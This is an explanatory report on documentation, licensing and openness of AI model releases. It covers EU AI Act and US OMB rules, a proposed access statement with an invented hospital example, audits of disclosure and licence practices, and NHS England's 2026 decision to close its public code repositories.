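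The guidelines are less clear about restrictions on use. One passage allows only terms about attribution and sharing the model under the same conditions. A later passage also allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" restricting uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular users. A Responsible AI Licence might therefore qualify if its list of forbidden uses was short and aimed at serious harm, although the Open Source Initiative would reject it.

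The provider also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The European Commission counts it as charging if academics use a model for free but businesses pay, if the model doesn't work without a paid support contract, or if people can use it only on the provider's website and have to pay or see advertisements there. Requiring users' personal data counts too, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. Optional paid services are acceptable, including a premium version with more features.

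Finally, the public information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what people need to build it into a product. This information partly replaces the documents the provider no longer has to prepare. A company that downloads an exempt model can expect to learn how to run it, but may not learn how the developer tested it or how much energy training used.

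None of these conditions requires the developer to publish training code or data, so a model can be free and open-source under the AI Act and still fail the Open Source AI Definition. The Commission says the copyright policy and training summary are still required because an open licence may reveal little about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

### Why systemic-risk models lose the exemption

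The exemption doesn't apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The law presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the ordinary threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model reaches the higher threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model lacks such capabilities.

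The exemption is partly a reward for transparency, since people can inspect a model whose weights and architecture are public. It is also meant to encourage research and innovation. But besides describing their models, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't meet any of these requirements. The authorities also need to know how the developer tested the model before release, which outsiders can't learn from the weights.

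The duty to protect against theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download. The other duties still apply after publication, although it will be harder for a provider to learn of incidents involving copies it doesn't run.

### When someone else modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model doesn't usually take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's approximate threshold for taking them on is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning doesn't make the model larger, so the company would have to train on about a third as much text as the original developer did.

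The hospital would be far below this threshold. Suppose the original model learned from 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the hospital trained it on 100,000 letters of 500 tokens each, going through them three times. That would be 150 million tokens, or 0.0015% of the original amount. Even a company above the threshold would only have to document its own changes and the new data.

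A company that can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model has to use a fixed figure, which is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. A developer can spare others this problem by publishing how much computation it used.

### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, access models to evaluate them, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model from the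 market. Such an order could stop official downloads of an open-weight model but couldn't retrieve existing copies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects providers to have already checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted the documents and appointed a representative. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. The copyright questions included the public training summary, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*. Open-source providers must also publish that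 summary.

By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In an open letter covered in the same issue, three research and advocacy groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and outside researchers, asked the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop its own ability to check. Required documentation generally has this weakness, because a regulator can receive a complete file without knowing whether it is accurate.

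The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, did not change the documentation duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, contains no amendments to the articles that set out those duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the new law neither suspends nor delays them.

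The main change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. Small and medium-sized companies will also get a simpler form for their technical documentation.

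One provision requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical help they will provide. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A programmer who publishes a name filter under such a licence therefore doesn't need an agreement with a company that uses it, but the developer of an open-weight language model may need one.

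The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, if the systems are intended for that purpose or lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and has no exemption for open-source systems. But when users get around a system's safeguards, the corrections the law expects depend partly on how the developer distributed the system, with open-source release given as an example. Developers who document which safeguards are built into the weights will be better able to show what they did.

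### The US memorandum on buying language models

Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets documentation rules for the language models that US federal agencies buy. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memorandum implements an executive order requiring these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

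Agencies must ask a vendor for at least four things: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for users; and a way to report outputs that break the rules. Vought notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about the model's standing instructions, content filters and test results, and about any changes made by a reseller. Where practicable, agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose weights.

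These requirements don't apply to language models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence. A footnote says the agency should still have procedures for checking such a model before using it. The memorandum doesn't define "free, open-source licence", so it is unclear whether a licence that forbids certain uses would count.

The exemption is reasonable in one respect, because an agency that downloads a model has no contract in which to set requirements. But it also has no vendor to ask for a missing document, so it has to rely on what the developer published or test the model itself. An agency that buys a product that contains an open model presumably still has to put its questions to the product's vendor, since the memorandum also covers models that vendors build into other software.

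The memorandum excludes national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

### The fields of an access statement

A developer who followed all these rules could still leave an outsider unsure what is available. An access statement would fill that gap. This short document would list each component of a release, who can get it, and on what terms. It isn't an existing standard, but most of its fields come from the formats and laws above.

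The statement starts by naming each **component**, because a developer may publish the code and withhold the weights. It then gives each component's **version and identifier**. CONSORT-AI requires the version because a test result applies only to the version tested. The identifier can be a hash, which lets people confirm that they have the right file even if somebody has renamed it or uploaded it elsewhere.

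The next field lists **what is missing**. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the developer withheld something or never had it. In *What Carries Forward?*, an audit of what developers disclose about the first stage of training, Islam and Zaman (2026) could record that disclosure was insufficient when the documents didn't mention a step, but not whether the developer had taken that step.

Documentation should give the **reason for withholding** any material, because the reason affects what an outsider can do next. If a hospital withholds letters to protect patients, another hospital can use its own. If a company withholds data because of a contract, someone else may be able to buy the same data. People can also challenge a stated reason. "For safety" is too vague to be useful, so the developer should name the harm it is worried about and say when it will reconsider.

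**Who may obtain it and how** should distinguish between direct download, registration, approval and hosted access. It should also list any limits by country and the hardware needed to run the model, since not everyone who can download a model can run it. If a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider under the AI Act.

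Each component needs its own **licence** entry, because a licence written for code may not suit weights or data. The EU and US exemptions also depend on the licence, so a vague entry such as "open" could leave a user with unexpected legal duties. If a component isn't available to outsiders, the entry should be "none".

**Upstream components** are the models, datasets and software the developer got from others. Users need to know about these components because each may have its own licence terms and faults. The entry should give each component's exact version and, for a model, how much computation was used to train it, if the developer knows.

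The statement should also cover **what carries over from the last version**. Developers often publish a long report with one version and a short one with the next, which leaves readers to guess whether the old details still apply. Islam and Zaman, who used 24 criteria, counted earlier information only if the developer had stated that it still held. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 each met 17 criteria, but OLMo 3 met three that OLMo 2 had missed, including one on the subject areas that the data covered, and missed three that OLMo 2 had met, including one on the computation used for the final training run. The developers may well have had the missing facts, and for anything that hadn't changed, a sentence saying so would have been enough to meet the criterion.

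The developer should report the results of **tests run without service guardrails**, which show how the model behaves with outside filters switched off. If a provider tests its hosted product with filters running but publishes the weights without them, the results would make the downloaded model look safer than it is. Neither the original model card nor the EU's conditions for open-source models has a separate entry for this. A developer that hasn't run such tests should say so, because readers could take a blank entry to mean that the tests found no problems.

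The last field is a **contact**. Model cards include one, and M-26-04 requires vendors to accept feedback from users. A named team or shared mailbox is better than one person's address, since people change jobs. Developers should also list here any components they no longer maintain.

### The hospital's access statement

Suppose the hospital published version 1 of its letter-drafting assistant last year and is now releasing version 2, which uses a newer open-weight model fine-tuned on the same letters. All the details below are invented. The hospital lists a hash for every public file in a separate document, and the table gives the rest of the information about each component.

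| Component and version | Who can get it and how | Licence | What is missing and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code, 2.0 | Anyone, from a public repository | Apache 2.0 | Passwords and server addresses, which would help an attacker |
| Prompts, 2.0 | Anyone, same repository | CC BY 4.0 | Two sentences from real letters, replaced by invented ones |
| Name filter, 1.1 | Anyone, same repository | Apache 2.0 | The list of patients it checks against, which is confidential |
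| Patient records | Hospital staff who treat the patient | None | All records, because of medical confidentiality; a description of their format is public |
| Architecture, running code and original weights, March 2026 release | Anyone, from the original developer's page; needs one large graphics processor | The original developer's Apache 2.0 licence | The original training data, which that developer hasn't published |
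| Fine-tuned weights, 2.0 | Nobody outside the hospital | None | The whole file, because it may reveal passages from letters; the hospital will review this in a year |
| Training code, 2.0 | Anyone, same repository | Apache 2.0 | Nothing |
| Past letters, 2019–2024 | Nobody outside the hospital | None | All letters, because of medical confidentiality; a datasheet is public |
| Test data, 2.0 | Anyone, same repository | CC BY 4.0 | 300 real letters from the hospital's own tests; 500 invented ones are public |
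| Written description, 2.0 | Anyone, from the hospital's website | CC BY 4.0 | Nothing |

CC BY 4.0 is a Creative Commons licence that lets people reuse text and data if they credit the source.

The remaining fields apply to the whole release. Under upstream components, the hospital lists the original model and the software libraries its code needs. It also gives the original developer's figure for training computation, so another hospital can check whether fine-tuning the model would make that hospital a provider under the AI Act.

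Under "What carries over", the hospital writes that the datasheet from version 1 still applies because the letters are the same. The name filter hasn't changed either. The old test results no longer apply because the new base model may make different mistakes and may have memorised different passages.

In the hospital's main test, another patient's name appeared in 6 of 500 drafts with the name filter off and in none with it on. The hospital reports both results because a second hospital that saw only the result with the filter on might conclude that the model never makes this mistake and leave the filter out. The hospital also reports an attempt to extract real letters from the fine-tuned model using the details in an appointment reminder, because that information exposed so much in the American study of family practice notes. Outsiders can't repeat either test on the hospital's own model,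 but they can fine-tune a model on their own letters, run the first test with the invented letters, and design an extraction test from the written description.

Programmers can write to the software team about bugs, and patients who think a letter has exposed their information can write to the hospital's data protection officer. For faults in the original model, the statement links to its developer.

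The document would be about two pages long, and most of the work would be gathering the information. A programmer may not know why a colleague left out a file, or whether anyone ever tested the model without the filter. Recording these details during development is easier than reconstructing them just before a release.

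## What audits find in published documentation

Researchers audit developers' documentation to find out what they publish. In some audits, they read a developer's official documents and count how many questions from a fixed list they can answer. Other audits use software to track licences across thousands of datasets, models and applications.

### What developers disclose about training

In October 2026, Islam and Zaman published an audit of 41 entries from 17 families of language models. An entry is one release, or a group of variants that share documentation. They looked only at pretraining, the first stage of training. They asked 24 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer had stated how much data it used, where the data came from and what hardware it used.

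With two exceptions, the study included only releases with an official technical report, which probably favours well-documented models. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and suggested scores, and both researchers then checked every decision against the documents. The second researcher could see the first one's decisions, so the study doesn't measure how often two people scoring independently would agree.

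An entry got a point only if its documents met the whole criterion, so a zero can mean that they met part of it. Meta's report on Llama 3.1, for example, gives the amount of computation used for pretraining but earned no point because it doesn't explain how Meta measured or estimated the figure.

The average score was 8.90 out of 24. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19, and the other 14 averaged 16.07. The researchers call those 14 "open source/reproducible" because they also give outsiders substantial access to training code and data. The best open-weight entry scored 10 and the worst open-source entry scored 14.

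| What the documents had to state or provide | Open-weight entries (of 27) | Open-source entries (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 23 | 14 |
| Type and number of processors | 9 | 10 |
| How the developer carried out each data-processing step | 6 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets used | 1 | 8 |
| Code for training and running the model | 0 | 14 |
| Share of each language in the data | 2 | 0 |
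| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters because a model that has already seen the test questions can get a high score from memory. Some developers reported overlap for a few tests, but the criterion required reporting it for every test.

Islam and Zaman acknowledge that their method produces part of the gap between the groups. They classified releases as open source based on their training code and data, then awarded points for some of the same things. All 14 open-source entries met the criteria on training code and on whether outsiders could reassemble the data, and no open-weight entry met either. These two criteria account for 2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

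Another four criteria cover licensed data and data from users of the developer's products. A developer that used no such data can earn these points by saying so, which is probably easier for a research group with no customers than for a large company. By the published counts, these four criteria account for about 3.7 points of the gap. Much of the rest reflects fuller documentation, especially of how developers processed their data.

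Some of the zeros are also misleading. No entry got the point for giving a third party access to the training data, even though Ai2 and others publish theirs, apparently because the criterion requires a named independent organisation. None of the open-source entries stated the share of each language in the required detail, but researchers could calculate it where the data is public.

### How disclosure changes between releases

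Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the next one in the same family. Across 24 comparisons in ten families, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Newer releases lost 38 points in total and gained 28. A lost point means only that the documents that clearly apply to the newer model no longer meet the criterion. The developer may not have deleted an old report or changed its practices. Artificial Analysis scores new releases by a similar rule. The first three DeepSeek entries scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3.

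Llama's score fell from 10 for Llama 1 to 6 for Llama 2, then rose to 8 for Llama 3.1. The report on Llama 1 named seven data sources and gave the share of each, including 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 4.5% from Wikipedia. The report on Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. Llama 3.1 gained three points for explaining how Meta processed the data and one for describing the hardware. It lost points because it no longer stated whether Meta had used data from its own products, or gave the mix of languages, so a researcher studying how well the model covers smaller languages had less information than before.

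OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but comparing only the totals would miss the three gains mentioned in the previous section and the three losses that offset them. OLMo 3 lost the points that OLMo 2 had earned for giving the computation figure, naming the owner of the computers, and stating whether the model was derived from another.

Of the seven unchanged totals, this was the only one where the two releases met different criteria. Two of the six increases, for Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi 3, also included losses. So three of the 13 comparisons where the total didn't fall included a loss that the total didn't show. Falls in the total were much more common.

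Some comparisons also involve quite different models. Phi 4's successor, for instance, is smaller and handles images and sound as well as text.

### Company-wide transparency scores

The 24 questions come from a larger audit by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It scores companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a company's main model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on the model's use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

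The average score for 13 companies was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the resources they used, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero in this area.

The fall from 58 to 40.69 probably overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Wan and colleagues left only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, so the researchers had to search for information about the other six.

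Searches of published documentation miss some information. When an AI agent repeated the researchers' search, it found additional information for an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information the researchers had found for an average of eight. The researchers combined both sets of results, but there may be more that neither search found.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

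Companies that publish weights aren't always open about other things. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose main models have downloadable weights, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are also downloadable and much more widely used, averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies. Most of the 13 keep the weights of their main models private.

### Openness rankings

The latest version of the European Open Source AI Index, from 27 August 2026, lists more than 120 models, apparently from most to least open. The first four are YuLan-Mini from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, BLOOMZ and OLMo. OpenAI's gpt-oss is near the middle, Llama 4 is about two-thirds of the way down, and xAI's Grok 2 and Proton's Lumo are last.

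IBM's Granite is below the middle of this list, even though IBM came first on the transparency index. The two audits covered different versions of Granite, but the main reason is probably that they measure different things. The transparency index gives points for facts about a company, such as how it organises its staff and who its largest customers are. The European index measures whether the data, code and papers are available. A company can answer many questions about its training data without releasing it.

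Training data is even harder to get for models that generate music. In *MusGO*, Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) adapted the method behind the European index to music and revised it after a survey of 110 people in the field. They rated 16 models as closed, partly open or fully open in each of eight essential categories, and noted which of five desirable extras, such as a model card, each model had. One researcher rated each model and two others reviewed the ratings.

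Only one of the 16 models, Stable Audio Open, had fully open training data. Eleven had full descriptions of how they were trained, and the other five had partial ones. Eight had all their source code published, two had some, and the remaining six had no published code or weights. All 16 had a web page with sound examples, but only MusicLDM had a datasheet.

Copyright is one likely reason, since record companies, publishers and musicians own much of the music that developers train on. But it doesn't explain why 15 models lack a datasheet. The researchers mainly chose models that claimed or seemed to be open, so music models in general may be less open than this sample.

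### "Open source" labels that don't fit

Proton advertises Lumo as open source. When the European Open Source AI Index criticised the label in August 2025, Proton replied that Lumo is a service that uses open models, including OLMo, rather than a model itself. The index's publishers then looked for Lumo's code and found only that of its mobile and web apps. Proton had not published the standing instructions or the method that decides which model answers a question.

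Proton had a point, because a service built on other developers' models shouldn't be judged as if the company had trained one itself. But Proton had told customers that they could check the code to confirm that Lumo was private and secure. It could accurately have said that the apps are open source, but inspecting an app doesn't show people what happens to their question after it reaches Proton's computers.

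Criticism can change what companies say. According to the same article, Mistral and others now call some models "open weights" instead of "open source".

The publishers of the European Open Source AI Index have also criticised OpenGPT-X, a German project, for falling short of its own claims, and Google for marketing its language model BERT as open source in 2018. OpenGPT-X and BERT are both in the top third of the current ranking, so a label can be inaccurate even when a release is more open than most. The criticism of Google is a little unfair, because the Open Source AI Definition did not appear until 2024.

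### Missing licences and thin documentation

Many developers don't state any licence terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 65.0% of models and 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag. Without a licence, copyright normally leaves all rights with the owner, so people who download a model or dataset may have no permission to reuse it.

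Published models and datasets often lack complete documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 21,902 of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face in July 2022 had a model card with any content. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards on the same site. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads.

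Those figures are old, and the site has grown enormously. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models. But similar problems appear in more recent work. Islam and Zaman cite a 2026 study by Pepe and colleagues that tracked model documentation on Hugging Face over time and found persistent gaps about datasets, bias, licences and terms of use. Audits of a few dozen famous models probably give too favourable a picture of documentation for other models.

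### Terms that change along the way

A dataset's licence may no longer be visible to someone using an application built with it. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model and then to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence.

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 of the applications use, is labelled Apache 2.0. That label does not show that nine of the model's 21 declared training datasets have no licence, or that three require anyone who shares an adapted version to keep the same terms.

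A small group of popular datasets, a tenth of those without a licence, accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a declared licence had been trained on an unlicensed dataset. If the owners of these datasets stated their terms, licensing would become clearer for many of the models trained on them.

When the dataset, model and application all had licences, permissive terms persisted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Each type of stricter licence persisted less than 7% of the time, and permissive terms usually replaced it. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications that use it do not have a licence of that kind.

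A changed licence label doesn't always mean someone broke the rules. A developer may not need the owner's permission to train on a dataset if the training counts as fair use under US copyright law, which courts decide case by case. An application's licence also normally covers its own code, so a program that only downloads StarCoder when it runs doesn't change StarCoder's terms.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, even when the application's own code has a different licence. People who read only the application's licence won't know which uses the model's licence forbids.

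The same study covered 1.6 million models and about 140,000 software repositories, and found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications, so most of these developers could fix the conflict by choosing another licence instead of replacing the model.

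Even datasets and models labelled with a permissive licence often lack the licence text that must accompany every copy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found this text missing from the files of 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications had both the text and a copyright notice, probably because programmers have been including such files for decades.

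The researchers argue that reuse without these files may fall outside the licence. The practical risk is uncertain, since a developer who has publicly labelled a model "MIT" would presumably find it hard to sue someone for relying on that label. Adding the file takes a few minutes, and a cautious company then doesn't have to guess whether it may reuse the model.

These three audits have the same five authors and mostly rely on labels and automated licence detection, so they may share mistakes. They can follow a chain only if the model's developer names its training data, which developers do for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. The results therefore describe popular models that are unusually well documented, and nobody knows whether licence compliance is better or worse among other models.

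A false licence label can be costly, and an audit that only checks whether a dataset has a licence will miss it. Such an audit would have passed Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under an MIT licence the books' owners had never granted. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. In a later case against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that obtaining and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

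### Checking the claims and rebuilding the model

As Books3 illustrates, none of these audits can verify whether a statement is true. If a developer reports that 4.5% of its training data came from Wikipedia, its documentation gets the same credit whether the real figure was 4.5% or 20%. To check, an auditor would need the training data, which only the developer has for most open-weight models.

Audits also rarely test whether the files work. The transparency index gives a point for releasing code that lets others train and run a model, even if the code doesn't match what the company used. The licence audits confirmed that applications contained instructions to load particular models, but not that the applications ran.

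Rebuilding a model is a much harder test than checking its documentation. The 14 open-source entries in Islam and Zaman's audit listed their data sources and where to find them, so they got credit for data that outsiders could reassemble. The researchers didn't try to collect the data or train anything.

In 2023, Together Computer and several partners tried to rebuild the training data for Llama 1. They assembled a public dataset called RedPajama by following the list of sources and proportions in Meta's report, then trained their own models on it. These models were not copies of Llama 1, because the list doesn't specify every choice Meta made when it filtered the text. Meta's report on Llama 2 doesn't name the sources of its training data, so nobody could have done the same from that report.

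When a developer has published the data, the training code and copies of the weights saved during training, an outsider can check the data and code without repeating the full training run. The outsider starts from one saved copy, continues the training briefly and compares the result with the next copy. Small differences are normal, but a large one would suggest that the published data or code isn't what the developer used.

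## Decisions to publish or close application code

Companies mostly decide for themselves how much code to publish. Public bodies in the United States and Britain have less freedom, at least formally, because both governments expect them to publish taxpayer-funded software unless there is a good reason not to. People disagreed publicly in 2026 about what counts as a good reason, when England's health service, NHS England, began making its code private because of advances in AI. Most of that code is ordinary software, but the same arguments apply to the application code around an AI model, which is also ordinary software.

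### The American rule and its four exceptions

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to share with one another the custom-developed code for AI applications in active use, whether agency staff or a contractor wrote it. Where practicable, agencies must also publish their AI code as open source and maintain it in a public repository (an online folder that holds a program's code and its change history).

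Agencies probably don't have to publish model weights. The duty to share within government expressly covers models and weights, but the duty to publish refers only to "AI code", and the sentence before it lists code, models and data separately.

Both duties have the same four exceptions:

- A law or regulation restricts sharing, such as patent law, export controls or the rules on classified information.
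- Sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security, confidential government information, individual privacy, or the public's rights or safety.
- A contract prevents the agency from sharing.
- Sharing would create an identifiable risk to the agency's mission, programmes or operations, or to the security of its systems or staff.

The last exception is broad, since almost any code could affect an agency's operations. "Identifiable" presumably means the agency must be able to name the risk, but OMB doesn't require agencies to record the risk or review it later. An agency can also trigger the contract exception itself by accepting a vendor's terms. OMB suggests that agencies consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor, but doesn't require such terms.

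Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits has built a tool that reads claim forms, lists missing documents and marks some claims for a fraud check. The exceptions might apply like this:

| Component | Share with other agencies | Publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Yes | Yes | No exception applies |
| Text-recognition module from a vendor | No | No | The contract forbids passing it on |
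| Weights fine-tuned on past claims | Only if tests show that they don't reveal claimants' details | No | Individual privacy |
| Scores that trigger a fraud check | Yes | No | Dishonest claimants could stay just below them |
| Passwords and server addresses | No | No | Security of the agency's systems |

An agency should consider the two duties separately. For example, another benefits agency could safely use the fraud scores, but publishing them would weaken the fraud check.

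The result also depends on how the programmers organised the tool. If they put the fraud scores in a separate file, the agency can publish everything else, but if they wrote the scores into the main program, the agency might withhold the whole program. OMB doesn't tell agencies to separate sensitive parts, so two agencies with nearly identical tools could reach opposite decisions and both comply.

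### What agencies must report about their code

Federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), most agencies had to post theirs online by 28 January 2026. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies were exempt.

Two of the inventory's fields concern code. One records whether the project includes custom-developed code, and the other provides a link if the code is open source. The inventory has no field for weights, or for the exception an agency relied on when it didn't publish the code.

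A researcher could search the inventories for tools that have custom code but no link, leaving out pilots, retired tools and tools still in development, because the sharing duty covers only applications in active use. Each result would be a reason to question the agency but not proof of a violation, because the agency may have had a valid exception or found publication impracticable. A missing answer may also be allowed, since agencies don't have to answer every question for some uses. They can report common uses, such as summarising long reports, as a group.

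OMB is stricter about hiding an AI tool from the public inventory than about withholding its code. An agency can't leave a tool out to conceal inefficiency or avoid embarrassment, but M-25-21 has no similar list of unacceptable reasons for keeping code private. Decisions to withhold code would be much easier to check if the inventory also recorded which of the four exceptions applied.

### NHS England's instruction to close its repositories

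NHS England's service standard requires new code to be open and reusable, but on 29 April 2026 the organisation sent staff an instruction, SDLC-8, that reversed this default. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), all repositories had to be private from 11 May unless there was "an explicit and exceptional need" and the organisation's Engineering Board had approved public access. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption.

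According to the instruction, AI was the main reason for acting now. Public repositories can reveal how a system is designed and configured, and AI models can now read and reason about large amounts of code. The instruction named Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. A spokesperson told Digital Health News that the restriction was temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of such models.

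HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, reported that NHS England had recently received a warning about flaws in open source software that the NHS uses. Vlad-Stefan Harbuz of the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access to Mythos, had found the flaws. Harbuz said they were "not unique to the NHS" but could seriously affect public services if exploited, and that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

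NHS England may also have had an older reason. In December 2025, months before the warning about Mythos, it removed its open source policy pages and called this a routine clean-up. A source quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025) instead blamed security concerns and a lack of capacity to maintain open source software. If the source was right, NHS England was already short of the staff needed to fix flaws quickly.

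Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, called the closure "a sensible temporary step" but expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it.

Many others objected. Terence Eden, who used to be head of open technology at the former NHS technology unit NHSX, had helped write the policies that NHS England was reversing. In *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*, he argued that most of the repositories contained data sets, guidance, research tools and website designs that couldn't realistically cause a security incident. He also said that publishing the code of the NHS's Covid contact-tracing app, which millions of people installed, had caused no security incidents.

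In *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), the Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, said that attackers can study a running system without its source code. It argued that closing the code mainly limits who can help find and fix problems.

### How many repositories NHS England has closed

Published counts of NHS England's public repositories vary widely, partly because they measure different things. NHS England's *Open Source Healthcare Statistics* listed 952 in June 2025 across the seven accounts that appear to belong to the organisation. The *NHS England* page of an independent directory of public-sector code gave a total of 1,287 in late May 2026 but described only 371 as active. The directory covers more accounts, and its total may include unmaintained repositories.

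In mid-May, Eden (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, put the number of repositories closed so far at nearly 200. *Open by Default After AI* (OpenSSF, 2026), a guest article published by the Open Source Security Foundation, found reports ranging from nearly 200 to over 850 and noted that the closure was still partial. Because 850 is most of the 952 repositories, that figure probably counts those the instruction covered, not those already closed.

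The most recent figures are in *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026), published by the Free Software Foundation Europe on 23 November. It reports that at least 152 repositories had disappeared from four NHS-related organisations since the start of September, and roughly a third since May. A third is about 320 if the starting total was 952, or about 430 if it was 1,287. Adding the 152 to Eden's figure of nearly 200 gives about 350, but this leaves out closures between mid-May and September. The total by late November was therefore probably between 300 and 450.

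This is an estimate, because the four organisations may not match the accounts in the older lists. The tracker that Näder cites also counts repositories missing from their old public address, so it may include some that staff moved or deleted for unrelated reasons.

### The Government Digital Service's alternative

The Government Digital Service (GDS) sets standards for digital services across the British government. On 14 May 2026, three days after NHS England's deadline, it published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance rejects "blanket closure in response to uncertainty" and tells public bodies to keep code open by default, though it doesn't name NHS England.

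A team that wants an exception has to describe, in a short threat model, who the attacker is, what the attacker would gain from publication, and how this could realistically lead to harm. The exception should be narrow and have an end date, and someone should reapprove it periodically.

If the agency published the fraud scores in the invented benefits tool, for example, a dishonest claimant could learn the exact score that triggers a check and design a false claim to score just below it. That is a good reason to withhold the scores. For the code that lists missing documents, the agency might be able to write only that publication could help a hacker find an unknown flaw faster. The same could be said of any program, so it would not justify an exception.

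GDS also sets a minimum standard for any system that the public can reach. The main requirements are:

- a named owner and a plan for maintaining the code
- a monitored address where people can report security flaws
- no passwords or sensitive operational details in the repository
- a secure design, with automatic checks for outdated components and leaked passwords
- agreed deadlines for fixing serious flaws

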